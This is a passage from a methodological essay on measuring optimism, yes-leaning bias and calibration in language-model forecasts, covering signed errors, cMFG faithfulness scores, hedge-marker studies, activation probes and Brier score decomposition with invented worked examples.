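| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The paper defines classical optimism as a positive first component and a negative second one, and pessimism as the reverse. None of the six models meets the definition of optimism. Gemini Pro meets that of pessimism and Haiku barely does, although the main results list both as optimistic. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both answers rather than from "directional optimism", which is hard to reconcile with counting it among the 14 optimistic models.

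They also call Sonnet's answers about failure nearly accurate because the average is close to 50. But the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody knows whether 50 is correct. All six models would be too optimistic if 40% of such plans succeed in real life, and too pessimistic if 60% do. We can still use the balanced estimates to compare models on the same scenarios. Gemini Flash was about five points more optimistic than Gemini Pro, a difference that Skew reduces to about one point.

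The paper has no control that separates optimism from a tendency to say yes. The researchers changed "a person" in the scenarios to "you" or "a close friend", which made a difference of less than two points. This reasonably tests whether models flatter the user, but a model can agree with the wording of a question whoever it is about. While writing the scenarios, the researchers also reviewed any pair whose sum was off by more than 20 points on average, in case the two questions were not true opposites. This may have removed some badly worded pairs, but it doesn't explain why the remaining sums are off.

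The items with stated probabilities don't rule out a lean towards yes either, since a model can copy the 25% or subtract it from 100. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a similar contrast in more complicated probability problems. Average errors in log-odds were between 0.07 and 0.13 when the problem supplied all the numbers, and between 0.63 and 0.72 when it described them in words. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) also found that irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold in forecasts of events based on stock returns. The scenarios about students and startups are full of details, so their probabilities could fail to sum to 100% for reasons other than optimism.

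The formula for Skew also undermines the self-debiasing test. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate positive outcomes and underestimate negative ones, and told it to correct for this. The average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they interpret as removing about a third of the model's Skew of +10. But a model that started with 60% for success and 50% for failure could follow the warning by changing both to 55%, and its Skew would still be +10. It is also unclear which questions the reported averages cover. If 49.5 is the average of both kinds of question, Skew was about −1 before the warning, rather than +10. If it covers only one kind, the warning's effect on Skew is unknown.

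The results do support the narrower conclusion that models answer opposite questions inconsistently, by an amount that is fairly stable for each model but can change with chat training. Qwen3-14B's move from +16.1 to −0.1 means that its answers to opposite questions became consistent, but it doesn't show whether the model became more or less hopeful.

### Signed errors for good and bad events

Optimism becomes measurable once events have resolved. The signed error of a forecast is its probability minus the outcome, the same difference that the Brier score squares. The researcher averages these errors separately for good events, E_G, and bad events, E_B. An optimistic model overestimates good events and underestimates bad ones, while a model with a yes-lean overestimates both. Half the difference therefore estimates optimism, and half the sum estimates the yes-lean:

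$$\text{optimism} = \frac{E_G - E_B}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{yes-lean} = \frac{E_G + E_B}{2}$$

Here is an invented example:

| Events | Number | Average forecast | Share that happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 52% | 40% | +12 points |
| Bad | 100 | 44% | 40% | +4 points |

Optimism is (12 − 4)/2 = 4 points and the yes-lean is (12 + 4)/2 = 8 points. A study of only the good events would have reported 12 points of optimism, three times the correct figure. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would change the optimism score to −4 and leave the yes-lean at 8, as it should.

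A result of four points is not yet convincing, because the 95% margin of error is about six points. This assumes that the events are independent and that the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.45, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.20. Reducing the margin to two points would take nearly 1,000 events of each kind. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not help much, because each event happens only once.

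People should label the events good or bad before anyone sees the forecasts, and set aside those they disagree about, such as the licensing law. The researcher should also wait until every deadline has passed before scoring the forecasts. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) explains why. An event can happen at any time before its deadline, but nobody can say it failed to happen until the deadline arrives. Early scoring includes too many events that happened, and in a simulation even a perfect forecaster's probabilities looked too low. If disasters tend to resolve earlier than good news, a model would seem to underestimate disasters and so look optimistic.

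Forecasts of quantities avoid the bias towards answering yes because there is no proposition to agree with. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) compared model forecasts with actual returns for a random sample of 10,000 stock-months. The model's expected returns were significantly higher than both the realized returns and the historical averages, but its estimate for a poor month (the 10th percentile) was lower than the historical figure. The forecasts were too optimistic about the average and apparently too pessimistic about poor months, so a single optimism score would have hidden part of the result.

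### Good and bad events with equal base rates

The signed-error method can give a misleading optimism score when good and bad events are not equally common. Suppose good events happen 10% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time, and a model pulls every forecast towards 50%, regardless of whether the event is good or bad. It might forecast 20% for the good events and 57% for the bad ones. The errors would be +10 and −3 points, so the model would get an optimism score of 6.5 points without favouring good outcomes.

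Matching the base rates removes this effect. For example, a researcher could use past data to choose a fall and a rise in unemployment that each occurred in 25% of past years, then ask the model for the probability of each. Suppose the model gives the fall 35% and the rise 20%. These are 10 points above and 5 points below the base rate, so the model leans towards the good outcome by 7.5 points and towards "yes" by 2.5. Neither question contains "not", and the researcher can get a first result without waiting a year.

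A lean towards good outcomes might be justified, since unemployment, for example, may be more likely to fall this year. Testing forecasts across many countries, dates and subjects makes it less likely that the evidence favors the good outcome every time, but only the eventual results can confirm that the model was too hopeful.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models matched evidence that a patient was improving or getting worse. Bad news changed the estimated risk by 4.8 percentage points more than good news did when the evidence was subtle, and by 19.7 points more when it was strong. The gap persisted after the researchers allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. It could reflect pessimism or a tendency to give more weight to evidence for "yes", because the models were estimating a risk and bad news made "yes" more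 likely. Asking for the chance of recovery as well would separate the two explanations.

Psychologists sometimes define optimism as expecting better luck for oneself than for others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of this kind. GPT-4o scored 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test has little bearing on forecasts about Congress or unemployment, where the model has no stake to compare with anyone else's.

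### Comparing a model with finance chiefs

Another possible standard is the optimism of people whose job involves forecasting. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers (CFOs) of public companies who had answered a long-running survey between 2002 and 2025. The model rated its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, as each executive had done. It had a company profile, up to 12 of the executive's earlier answers, and web search with instructions to ignore anything after the survey date.

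Across 6,075 matched responses, the model's average was 56.6 and the executives' was 60.1. The model's scores accounted for 27% of the variation in the executives' answers, mostly because some prompts included the executive's earlier answers. The figure was 10% for executives with no earlier answers in the prompt and 49% for those with more than three. Without earlier answers, the model gave nearly everyone in the same quarter a similar score, and the spread of its scores was about one-fourth that of the real answers.

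GPT-5.4's optimism ratings were 3.5 points lower than the finance chiefs', but the prompt told it to imitate each person's habits, including their "optimism bias", so the gap doesn't show how optimistic its own forecasts would be. The ratings also aren't probabilities, and nobody can later check whether a rating of 60 was too high. Graham and colleagues make clear that they are predicting executives' answers, not the economy, so if the executives were too hopeful, a perfect imitation would be too.

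Another of their questions could test optimism directly. They had the model predict each executive's forecast of the company's revenue growth over the next 12 months. The match was much weaker, with the model's predictions explaining 7% of the variation in the executives' forecasts, but companies later report their actual revenue. Subtracting the reported growth from the executives' forecasts and the model's predictions would show how far the executives had overestimated growth and whether the model had reproduced their errors.

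## Comparing the wording with the model's own confidence

A researcher can check whether the wording of a forecast about 2028 matches the model's own confidence without waiting for 2028 to end. This match is called faithful calibration, and it doesn't require the forecast to be right. If a model has very high confidence that the licensing law will pass and writes that it "will certainly pass", the wording is faithful even if Congress then rejects the law. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a faithful "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

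### From claims to a score

The usual method comes from Yona and colleagues. A judge model splits an answer into claims and scores the decisiveness of each one, with the scoring errors described earlier. The researcher then puts the same question to the model 20 more times, and the judge counts how many of the new answers contradict each claim. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of new answers that don't contradict it, so if eight of the 20 do, the confidence is 0.6. For n claims with decisiveness d and confidence c, the faithfulness score is:

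$$F = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|d_i-c_i|$$

Here is an invented answer with three claims:

| Claim | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.2, so F is high, at 0.8, even though the second claim sounds almost certain and the model contradicts it in 60% of the new answers. Reporting the largest gap alongside F would reveal this mismatch. F also doesn't show whether the wording was too firm or too cautious. The average of decisiveness minus confidence does, and here it is +0.2, which means the wording was too firm on average.

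Yona and colleagues used trivia questions with short answers, usually containing one claim. Long forecasts are harder because the new samples may not mention a given claim. Suppose a forecast warns of a chip shortage, and only one of 20 new forecasts mentions chips, also predicting a shortage. None of the 20 contradicts the warning, so the model's confidence in it comes out as 1. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has the judge decide whether each new answer supports the claim, counting "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "not applicable" as 0.5. Under that rule, the confidence is 0.53 if the judge marks the 19 forecasts that don't mention chips "not applicable" and 0.05 if it marks them "no". It is safer to ask the model about the chip shortage directly, because the result depends so much on how the judge treats forecasts that don't mention it.

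### What a cMFG score means

A model that never hedges can still get a high average F over many answers. If every claim has a decisiveness of 1, F equals the model's confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 scores 0.8 and one with an average of 0.5 scores 0.5, although neither has adjusted its wording to its confidence.

To make models comparable, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. They average F within each bin and then average the ten results, so that every level of confidence counts equally. They call this conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, for an overall score of 0.5.

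Yona and colleagues therefore use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has no relation to confidence. This is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but other kinds of unrelated wording score higher. If decisiveness is always d, and confidence is spread evenly within the bins, the score is:

$$\text{cMFG} = 1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

| Decisiveness of the answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.50 |
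| 0 or 1, at random | 0.50 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, at random | 0.67 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal to the model's confidence | 1.00 |

Wording unrelated to the model's confidence can score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. Yona, Geva and Matias report that leading models in 2026 typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and they interpret this as weak alignment between wording and confidence. The scores alone don't establish any link, because a model that attached "likely" to every answer would score about 0.71.

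In the original 2024 results, five Gemini and GPT models wrote no hedges when asked plain questions, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70. But when Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best results, the correlation was weak, because the models often hedged in the wrong places.

A simple control is to shuffle the decisiveness scores among the answers and recalculate cMFG. Shuffling keeps the overall amount of hedging but breaks any link with confidence. If a model scores 0.70 before shuffling and 0.69 after, its wording is almost unrelated to its confidence. A drop to 0.52 would show that the two are linked.

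### Whether a model has its own meaning for "probably"

These scores rely on the assumption that a model uses words the way people would understand them. But a model might write "perhaps" when its confidence is very high. If it used the word consistently, a reader who knew this could still learn something from it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

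For each marker, Liu and Cohan calculated the marker internal confidence, which is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that marker. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value for "probably" is 0.8. They then used these values to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 for new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 for questions from a different one. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

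They also checked whether a model's markers kept the same order, from least to most confident, across datasets. At first the order looked quite stable, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker too. Removing it weakened the rank correlation in four of these five models:

| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
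|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Most of these models distinguish hedged sentences from unhedged ones fairly reliably, but they distinguish one hedge from another much less consistently.

A model can have a small prediction error because all its markers go with roughly the same confidence. Its confidence is then easy to predict, but a reader learns very little from its choice of marker. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, and its markers also had very similar values, with a standard deviation of only about 8% of their average.

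The larger errors across datasets are a reason not to build a dictionary of a model's hedges from trivia questions and apply it to forecasts about elections or chip production. A dictionary built from forecasts on one topic might work better, but Liu and Cohan did not study long texts, where a sentence may contain several markers.

### Prompts and training that aim for faithful wording

*MetaFaith* is the largest test of whether prompts can fix the mismatch. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. When the prompts didn't ask for uncertainty, the models' average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several ordinary prompts for each dataset raised the range to 0.50 to 0.62.

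They then wrote system prompts that describe the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a good awareness of its own uncertainty, and give examples of hedging. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. In a human evaluation, people preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. To find out what caused the improvement, Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and kept the examples. These are the scores on one set of trivia questions, with ranges where prompts written by two different models gave different results:

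| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedging | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone account for more than half of each model's gain. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, so the models may simply have hedged more, regardless of their confidence. Liu and Cohan's results support this possibility. When they used a similar prompt on four models, the markers' confidence values moved closer together in every model, so the choice of marker became less informative.

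Methods designed to match confidence with accuracy can make the wording less faithful. Liu and colleagues tried three such methods on four models and four datasets. Two of them cut cMFG from at least 0.51 to between 0.10 and 0.29. The third, temperature scaling, adjusts a model's confidence with a single number fitted to test answers. It left cMFG between 0.47 and 0.69 and raised it in half of the 16 comparisons.

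Models can also be trained to express their confidence faithfully. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained models to attach a number to each sentence that matched their confidence. The training gave extra weight to faithful answers when the model had also judged its own faithfulness correctly, which improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. A second model then rewrote the answers, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also rewrites finished answers, and reports better faithfulness and calibration than with prompting. In such systems, the hedges depend partly on how the rewriting is done, so a researcher should also save the numbers and the original text.

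### Three estimates of confidence for the same reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working notes before they answer, and these notes contain plenty of hedges. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the wording of each step with three estimates of the model's confidence:

- **Internal states:** a score that combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries doubt over from earlier steps.
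- **Token probabilities:** a score based on how strongly the model favors a few possible next words.
- **Repeated continuations:** the share of ten new continuations, all starting from the same point, that agree with the original step.

The table gives average results for two of the seven models:

| Estimate | DeepSeek-R1-8B confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B faithfulness | QwQ-32B confidence | QwQ-32B faithfulness |
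|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

QwQ is less confident than DeepSeek by token probabilities but more confident by the other two estimates. DeepSeek's wording is more faithful by two estimates, while QwQ's is very slightly more faithful by the third. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence across whole sets of notes was 0.63 with token probabilities and only 0.10 with repeated continuations. Some of the higher correlation is expected, since token probabilities depend on the choice of words as well as on belief in the claim.

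Subtracting the estimates from decisiveness also requires putting both on the same scale. Gani and colleagues divide the raw token score by 8 and cap it at 1. Dividing by 10 instead would lower every uncapped value by a fifth and change the faithfulness scores, even though the model would be the same. Correlations are less sensitive to this choice, which is a good reason to report them too.

These faithfulness scores aren't comparable with the earlier cMFG figures. Confidence in reasoning notes often falls within a narrow range, leaving many of the ten bins empty, so Gani and colleagues average only over the range that each model uses. This is sensible, but it changes the baseline score. A model whose confidence always lies between 0.7 and 0.9 can score about 0.8 by sounding certain every time.

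Reasoning training can add hesitant wording without reducing confidence. On a set of graduate-level questions, average decisiveness was 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 for a version trained on reasoning examples, while confidence estimated from internal states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Prompts like those in *MetaFaith* left the average faithfulness of the reasoning models roughly unchanged. A study of forecasts should therefore score the finished text separately from any working notes, because phrases like "wait, maybe not" in those notes can be a style the model learned in training.

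### Consistent about the sentence, unsure about the event

The repeated-sample method can give badly misleading results when applied directly to forecasts. Suppose a model writes "Congress is likely to pass the law" in all ten samples. No sample contradicts another, so the method gives a confidence of 1. The decisiveness of "likely" is about 0.7, so F is 0.7 and the study records unnecessary hedging. But the samples show only that the model consistently writes the same sentence. It may give the law a 70% chance every time, in which case "likely" is the right word.

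The problem is less serious for trivia. A model that doesn't know whether someone was born in 1961 or 1962 will often give different years in different samples, so disagreement is a reasonable sign of doubt. With forecasts, a model can be very unsure about an event and still describe its uncertainty the same way every time.

Forcing a yes-or-no prediction in each sample doesn't solve this. A model that gives the law a 70% chance may answer "yes" all ten times because "yes" is the better guess, and the share of "yes" answers would make the model look certain.

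The right comparison is with a probability for the event, obtained separately. In new conversations, the researcher asks several times for the probability that Congress will pass the law by the deadline, and averages the answers. The prompt should not include the written forecast, or the model may just translate its own "likely" into a number. Asking some of the time for the probability that the law won't pass, and combining the answers into the balanced estimate described earlier, reduces the effect of a yes-lean. The judge should score decisiveness without seeing these numbers. Invented figures for three forecasts show how much the choice matters:

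| Wording | Decisiveness | Agreement among samples | Gap | Separate probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is likely to pass" | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| "will certainly pass" | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| "has a 30% chance of passing" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

When forecasts are scored by agreement among samples, the only one that misrepresents the model's probability scores best, and the third, which states the probability exactly, scores worst.

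Repeated samples still measure how stable the probability is. If the ten answers range from 40% to 95%, their average is only a rough guess, and the spread belongs in the separate column for certainty about a probability.

### Reading confidence from a forecasting model's activations

A stated probability is also text the model generates, and it may poorly reflect what the model has worked out internally. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for a better estimate in the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The model answered questions such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing, usually after reading several news articles, and stated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to predict whether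 each answer would be correct.

The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Most of the calibration error in the stated probabilities came from overconfidence above 50%. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. But the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Each scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time.

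Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". For this model, the evidence also fits a simpler explanation. The probe learned from many resolved questions how often the model is right, and a table that converts a stated 93% into 70% could make much the same correction. In a separate test on mathematics problems, using a model trained to be well calibrated, stated confidence adjusted in this way had a slightly lower calibration error (0.125) than a probe (0.143).

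The evidence of unreported information is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general model. Its probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the stated probability did, even after the researchers excluded cases where the model had written a probability while reasoning. For a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a similar check, although the probe was much better calibrated.

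Another reason to be careful with agreement among samples is that it depends heavily on temperature, which the researcher chooses. In the study, the share of Eternis-Forecaster's samples that gave its most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, while the average stated probability stayed near 50%. Comparing two models' agreement therefore requires sampling both at the same temperature.

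### How much the written reasoning reveals

To see when the model settles on a forecast, Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank. It gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and a different one on the other third. Its stated confidence was strongly correlated with its confidence after reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 across questions). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The forecast was thus largely fixed once the model had read the question and the articles.

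The researchers also tested whether the reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the smaller model's prompt and compared the new probabilities and reasoning with the originals. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between samples.

That 23% may be too high. Each probability was an average of only three answers, so some of the shifts could be due to chance. If single answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, even if the article had no effect. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by word and character similarity, which could miss a small edit that changes the argument.

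A probe tracked changes in the forecast more closely than the written reasoning did. Across these tests and others in which the researchers inserted a misleading article, the probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time. It did so in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. But probes need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't use them on models available only through a company's website or API.

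The model disclosed the influence of the misleading articles more often. It adopted the false evidence and cited it in its reasoning on 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A forecast's explanation that a particular report changed the estimate may well be accurate, but unmentioned reports may also have influenced the estimate.

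## Scoring the wording against what happened

A model's wording can match its own confidence exactly and still mislead readers, because that confidence may be too high. To find out, a researcher has to turn the sentences of a forecast into probabilities and compare them with events:

1. Find every claim about the future, keep the resolvable ones, and rewrite each as a yes-or-no question with a deadline.
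2. Convert the wording of each claim into a probability, using a table chosen before looking at any outcomes.
3. After the last deadline, have someone who has not seen the probabilities decide which events happened.
4. Compute the Brier score and split it into its parts.
5. Test whether hedge density or other text measures predict the errors.

The first step needs care because small words change the question. The question-writing rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) distinguish "by December 2028", which covers any time up to then, from "in December 2028", which covers only that month. A claim that appears in three places in a scenario should count once.

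### Three writers

Hedge density can't replace these steps. Suppose three writers each use one 20-word sentence per forecast, and a researcher reads "likely" as 70% and "almost certain" as 95%:

| Writer | Wording | Events | Happened | Hedges per thousand words | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "likely" | 10 | 7 | 50 | 0.21 |
| B | "likely" | 10 | 4 | 50 | 0.33 |
| C | "almost certain" | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0.0475 |

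The hedge densities come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's lexicon, which lists "likely" as a hedge but doesn't list "almost certain" as either a hedge or a booster.

Writers A and B express their confidence in the same words, but A is calibrated and B is badly overconfident, so counting those words can't distinguish them. Writer C is also calibrated but uses none of the hedges on the list. Anyone who took hedging as a sign of good judgment would trust B more than C.

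### Calibration, discrimination and base uncertainty

Writer C has by far the lowest Brier score, but this doesn't make C the best forecaster. Foster and Hart's split into calibration and refinement can go one step further, using a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It sorts n forecasts into groups that share the same probability:

$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

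Group k has n_k forecasts with probability p_k, and a share f_k of its events happened. The share for all events is f. Discrimination lowers the score when events in some groups happen more often than in others. Like refinement, it ignores whether the groups with higher probabilities are the ones where events happened more often. Base uncertainty depends only on the events. It is 0.25 when half of them happen and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do.

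| Writer | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| One writer with A's and C's forecasts | 0 | 0.014 | 0.116 | 0.102 |

C's score is low because the events were easy to predict. Neither A nor C shows any discrimination, since each used one phrase for everything. If a single writer had made all 30 of A's and C's forecasts, that writer would show some discrimination, because the "almost certain" events happened more often than the "likely" ones.

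Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied this split to real forecasts. They gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to search. On the more recent questions, a Claude Opus model's score was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The 0.215 is the base uncertainty, which is also the score for forecasting the overall share of events that happened every time. The model beat this simple forecast by only 0.022, and the smaller of the two Qwen models did worse than it. Every model would have looked better compared with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

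### Reading "likely" as 60% or 80%

The scores also depend on the number assigned to "likely":

| Reading of "likely" | Writer A's Brier score | Writer B's Brier score | Writer B's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Moving the reading from 60% to 80% raises B's Brier score by 0.12, as large as the gap between A and B at 70%. B is overconfident under all three readings. The result for A depends on the reading, because A looks too cautious at 60% and too confident at 80%, with a Brier score of 0.22 both times. Researchers should therefore report results for several readings and rely most on conclusions that hold for all of them.

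A judge model would probably make B look even more overconfident, given the high readings that Petridis and colleagues found. Choosing the reading after seeing the outcomes is worse, because reading B's "likely" as 40% would remove the calibration error even though few readers would understand the word that way.

### Testing whether hedges predict errors

For the last step, comparing the Brier scores of hedged and unhedged forecasts is misleading. In the example, A's and B's hedged forecasts average 0.27 and C's forecasts average 0.0475. But hedges usually go with middling probabilities, which have worse expected scores, so they will appear to predict error even when the forecaster has made no mistake. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while one of 95% has an expected score of 0.0475.

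Subtracting the expected score, p(1 − p), solves this. The result is the excess error:

$$x = (p-o)^2 - p(1-p) = (2p-1)(p-o)$$

Its average is zero for calibrated forecasts, positive if the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, and negative if they are too close to 50%. It is zero for Writers A and C and 0.12 for Writer B. (A forecast of exactly 50% always gets zero, so it adds no information to this test.)

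The researcher can then compare the excess error of heavily and lightly hedged forecasts on the same topic and of similar length. Using probabilities taken from the wording shows whether hedged sentences mislead readers less than firm ones. The comparison is worth repeating with probabilities that the model outputs separately, to see whether the wording contains any information that the number leaves out.

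### Wording and accuracy on factual questions

Most studies that compare wording with the truth use factual questions, because the answers are already available. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 such questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and did not ask the models to express uncertainty. Each question also had a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

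The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging was a weak sign of error. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one would be more hedged 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the key detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0% of attempted answers, but the share of wrong answers that the models hedged rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

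The study's prompt asked for concise answers, which discourages qualifications, and the coders put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement. Both choices may have weakened the link.

Hedges in a model's working notes seem more informative. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested seven reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. They divided the number of hedges in the notes by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me verify". This ratio was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 75% of the time. When the notes contained no hedges, the answer was right 96% of the time.

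But this covers only a quarter of the answers, and the share varied greatly by model. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes had no hedges, while only seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775 notes had none, and three of those seven led to wrong answers. Part of the signal may also come from length, which the ratio doesn't adjust for. The length of the notes alone distinguished right from wrong answers about 70% of the time. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which had models classify classroom talk, likewise found "might" and "could" more common per hundred words in incorrect explanations.

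### How often each marker is right

A researcher can score each marker separately by measuring marker accuracy, the share of answers containing that marker that are correct. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 are right, the marker accuracy is 80%. Liu and Cohan's measure instead compares the marker with the model's own confidence.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* measured how often seven models, including GPT-4o, were correct when they used each marker, on seven sets of questions about subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. The researchers then used each marker's accuracy on one part of a set to predict its accuracy on other questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same set, but 17.7 points on a different set. When a model's markers were ranked by accuracy, the average rank correlation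 between sets was only 0.21.

A marker's accuracy mostly followed the difficulty of the questions, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two. On harder questions, the models seem to have kept using the same words while being wrong more often. If "probably" had a stable meaning, a model would use it less often on harder questions but be right about as often when it did.

The models' stated numerical confidence had an average calibration error of 16.6 points, twice the error of the markers within a set. This isn't a reason to prefer words to numbers, because the comparison favors the markers. The researchers had adjusted the markers using known answers but left the numbers as the models gave them.

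For forecasts, the equivalent is to count how often the events that a model calls "likely" happen, separately for each topic.

### Scoring long texts claim by claim

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of scoring to whole paragraphs in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They had versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, write biographies of 500 people. Another model, Claude 2, split each biography into claims, removed the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also assigned each remaining claim a probability, copying stated percentages and converting phrases with the help of a short list of values from a study of human readers. Pooling the claims from all the biographies gave enough to measure calibration.

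They also defined a text as linguistically calibrated if its readers can give calibrated answers to related questions, which removes the need for a table of phrases. In their tests, human and simulated readers had to rely on the text and ignore what they already knew. The same approach would work for a scenario: readers could use the text to estimate the chance that Congress passes the licensing law, and the researcher would score their estimates once the outcome was known. Unlike a table, readers can take account of context and several hedges at once.

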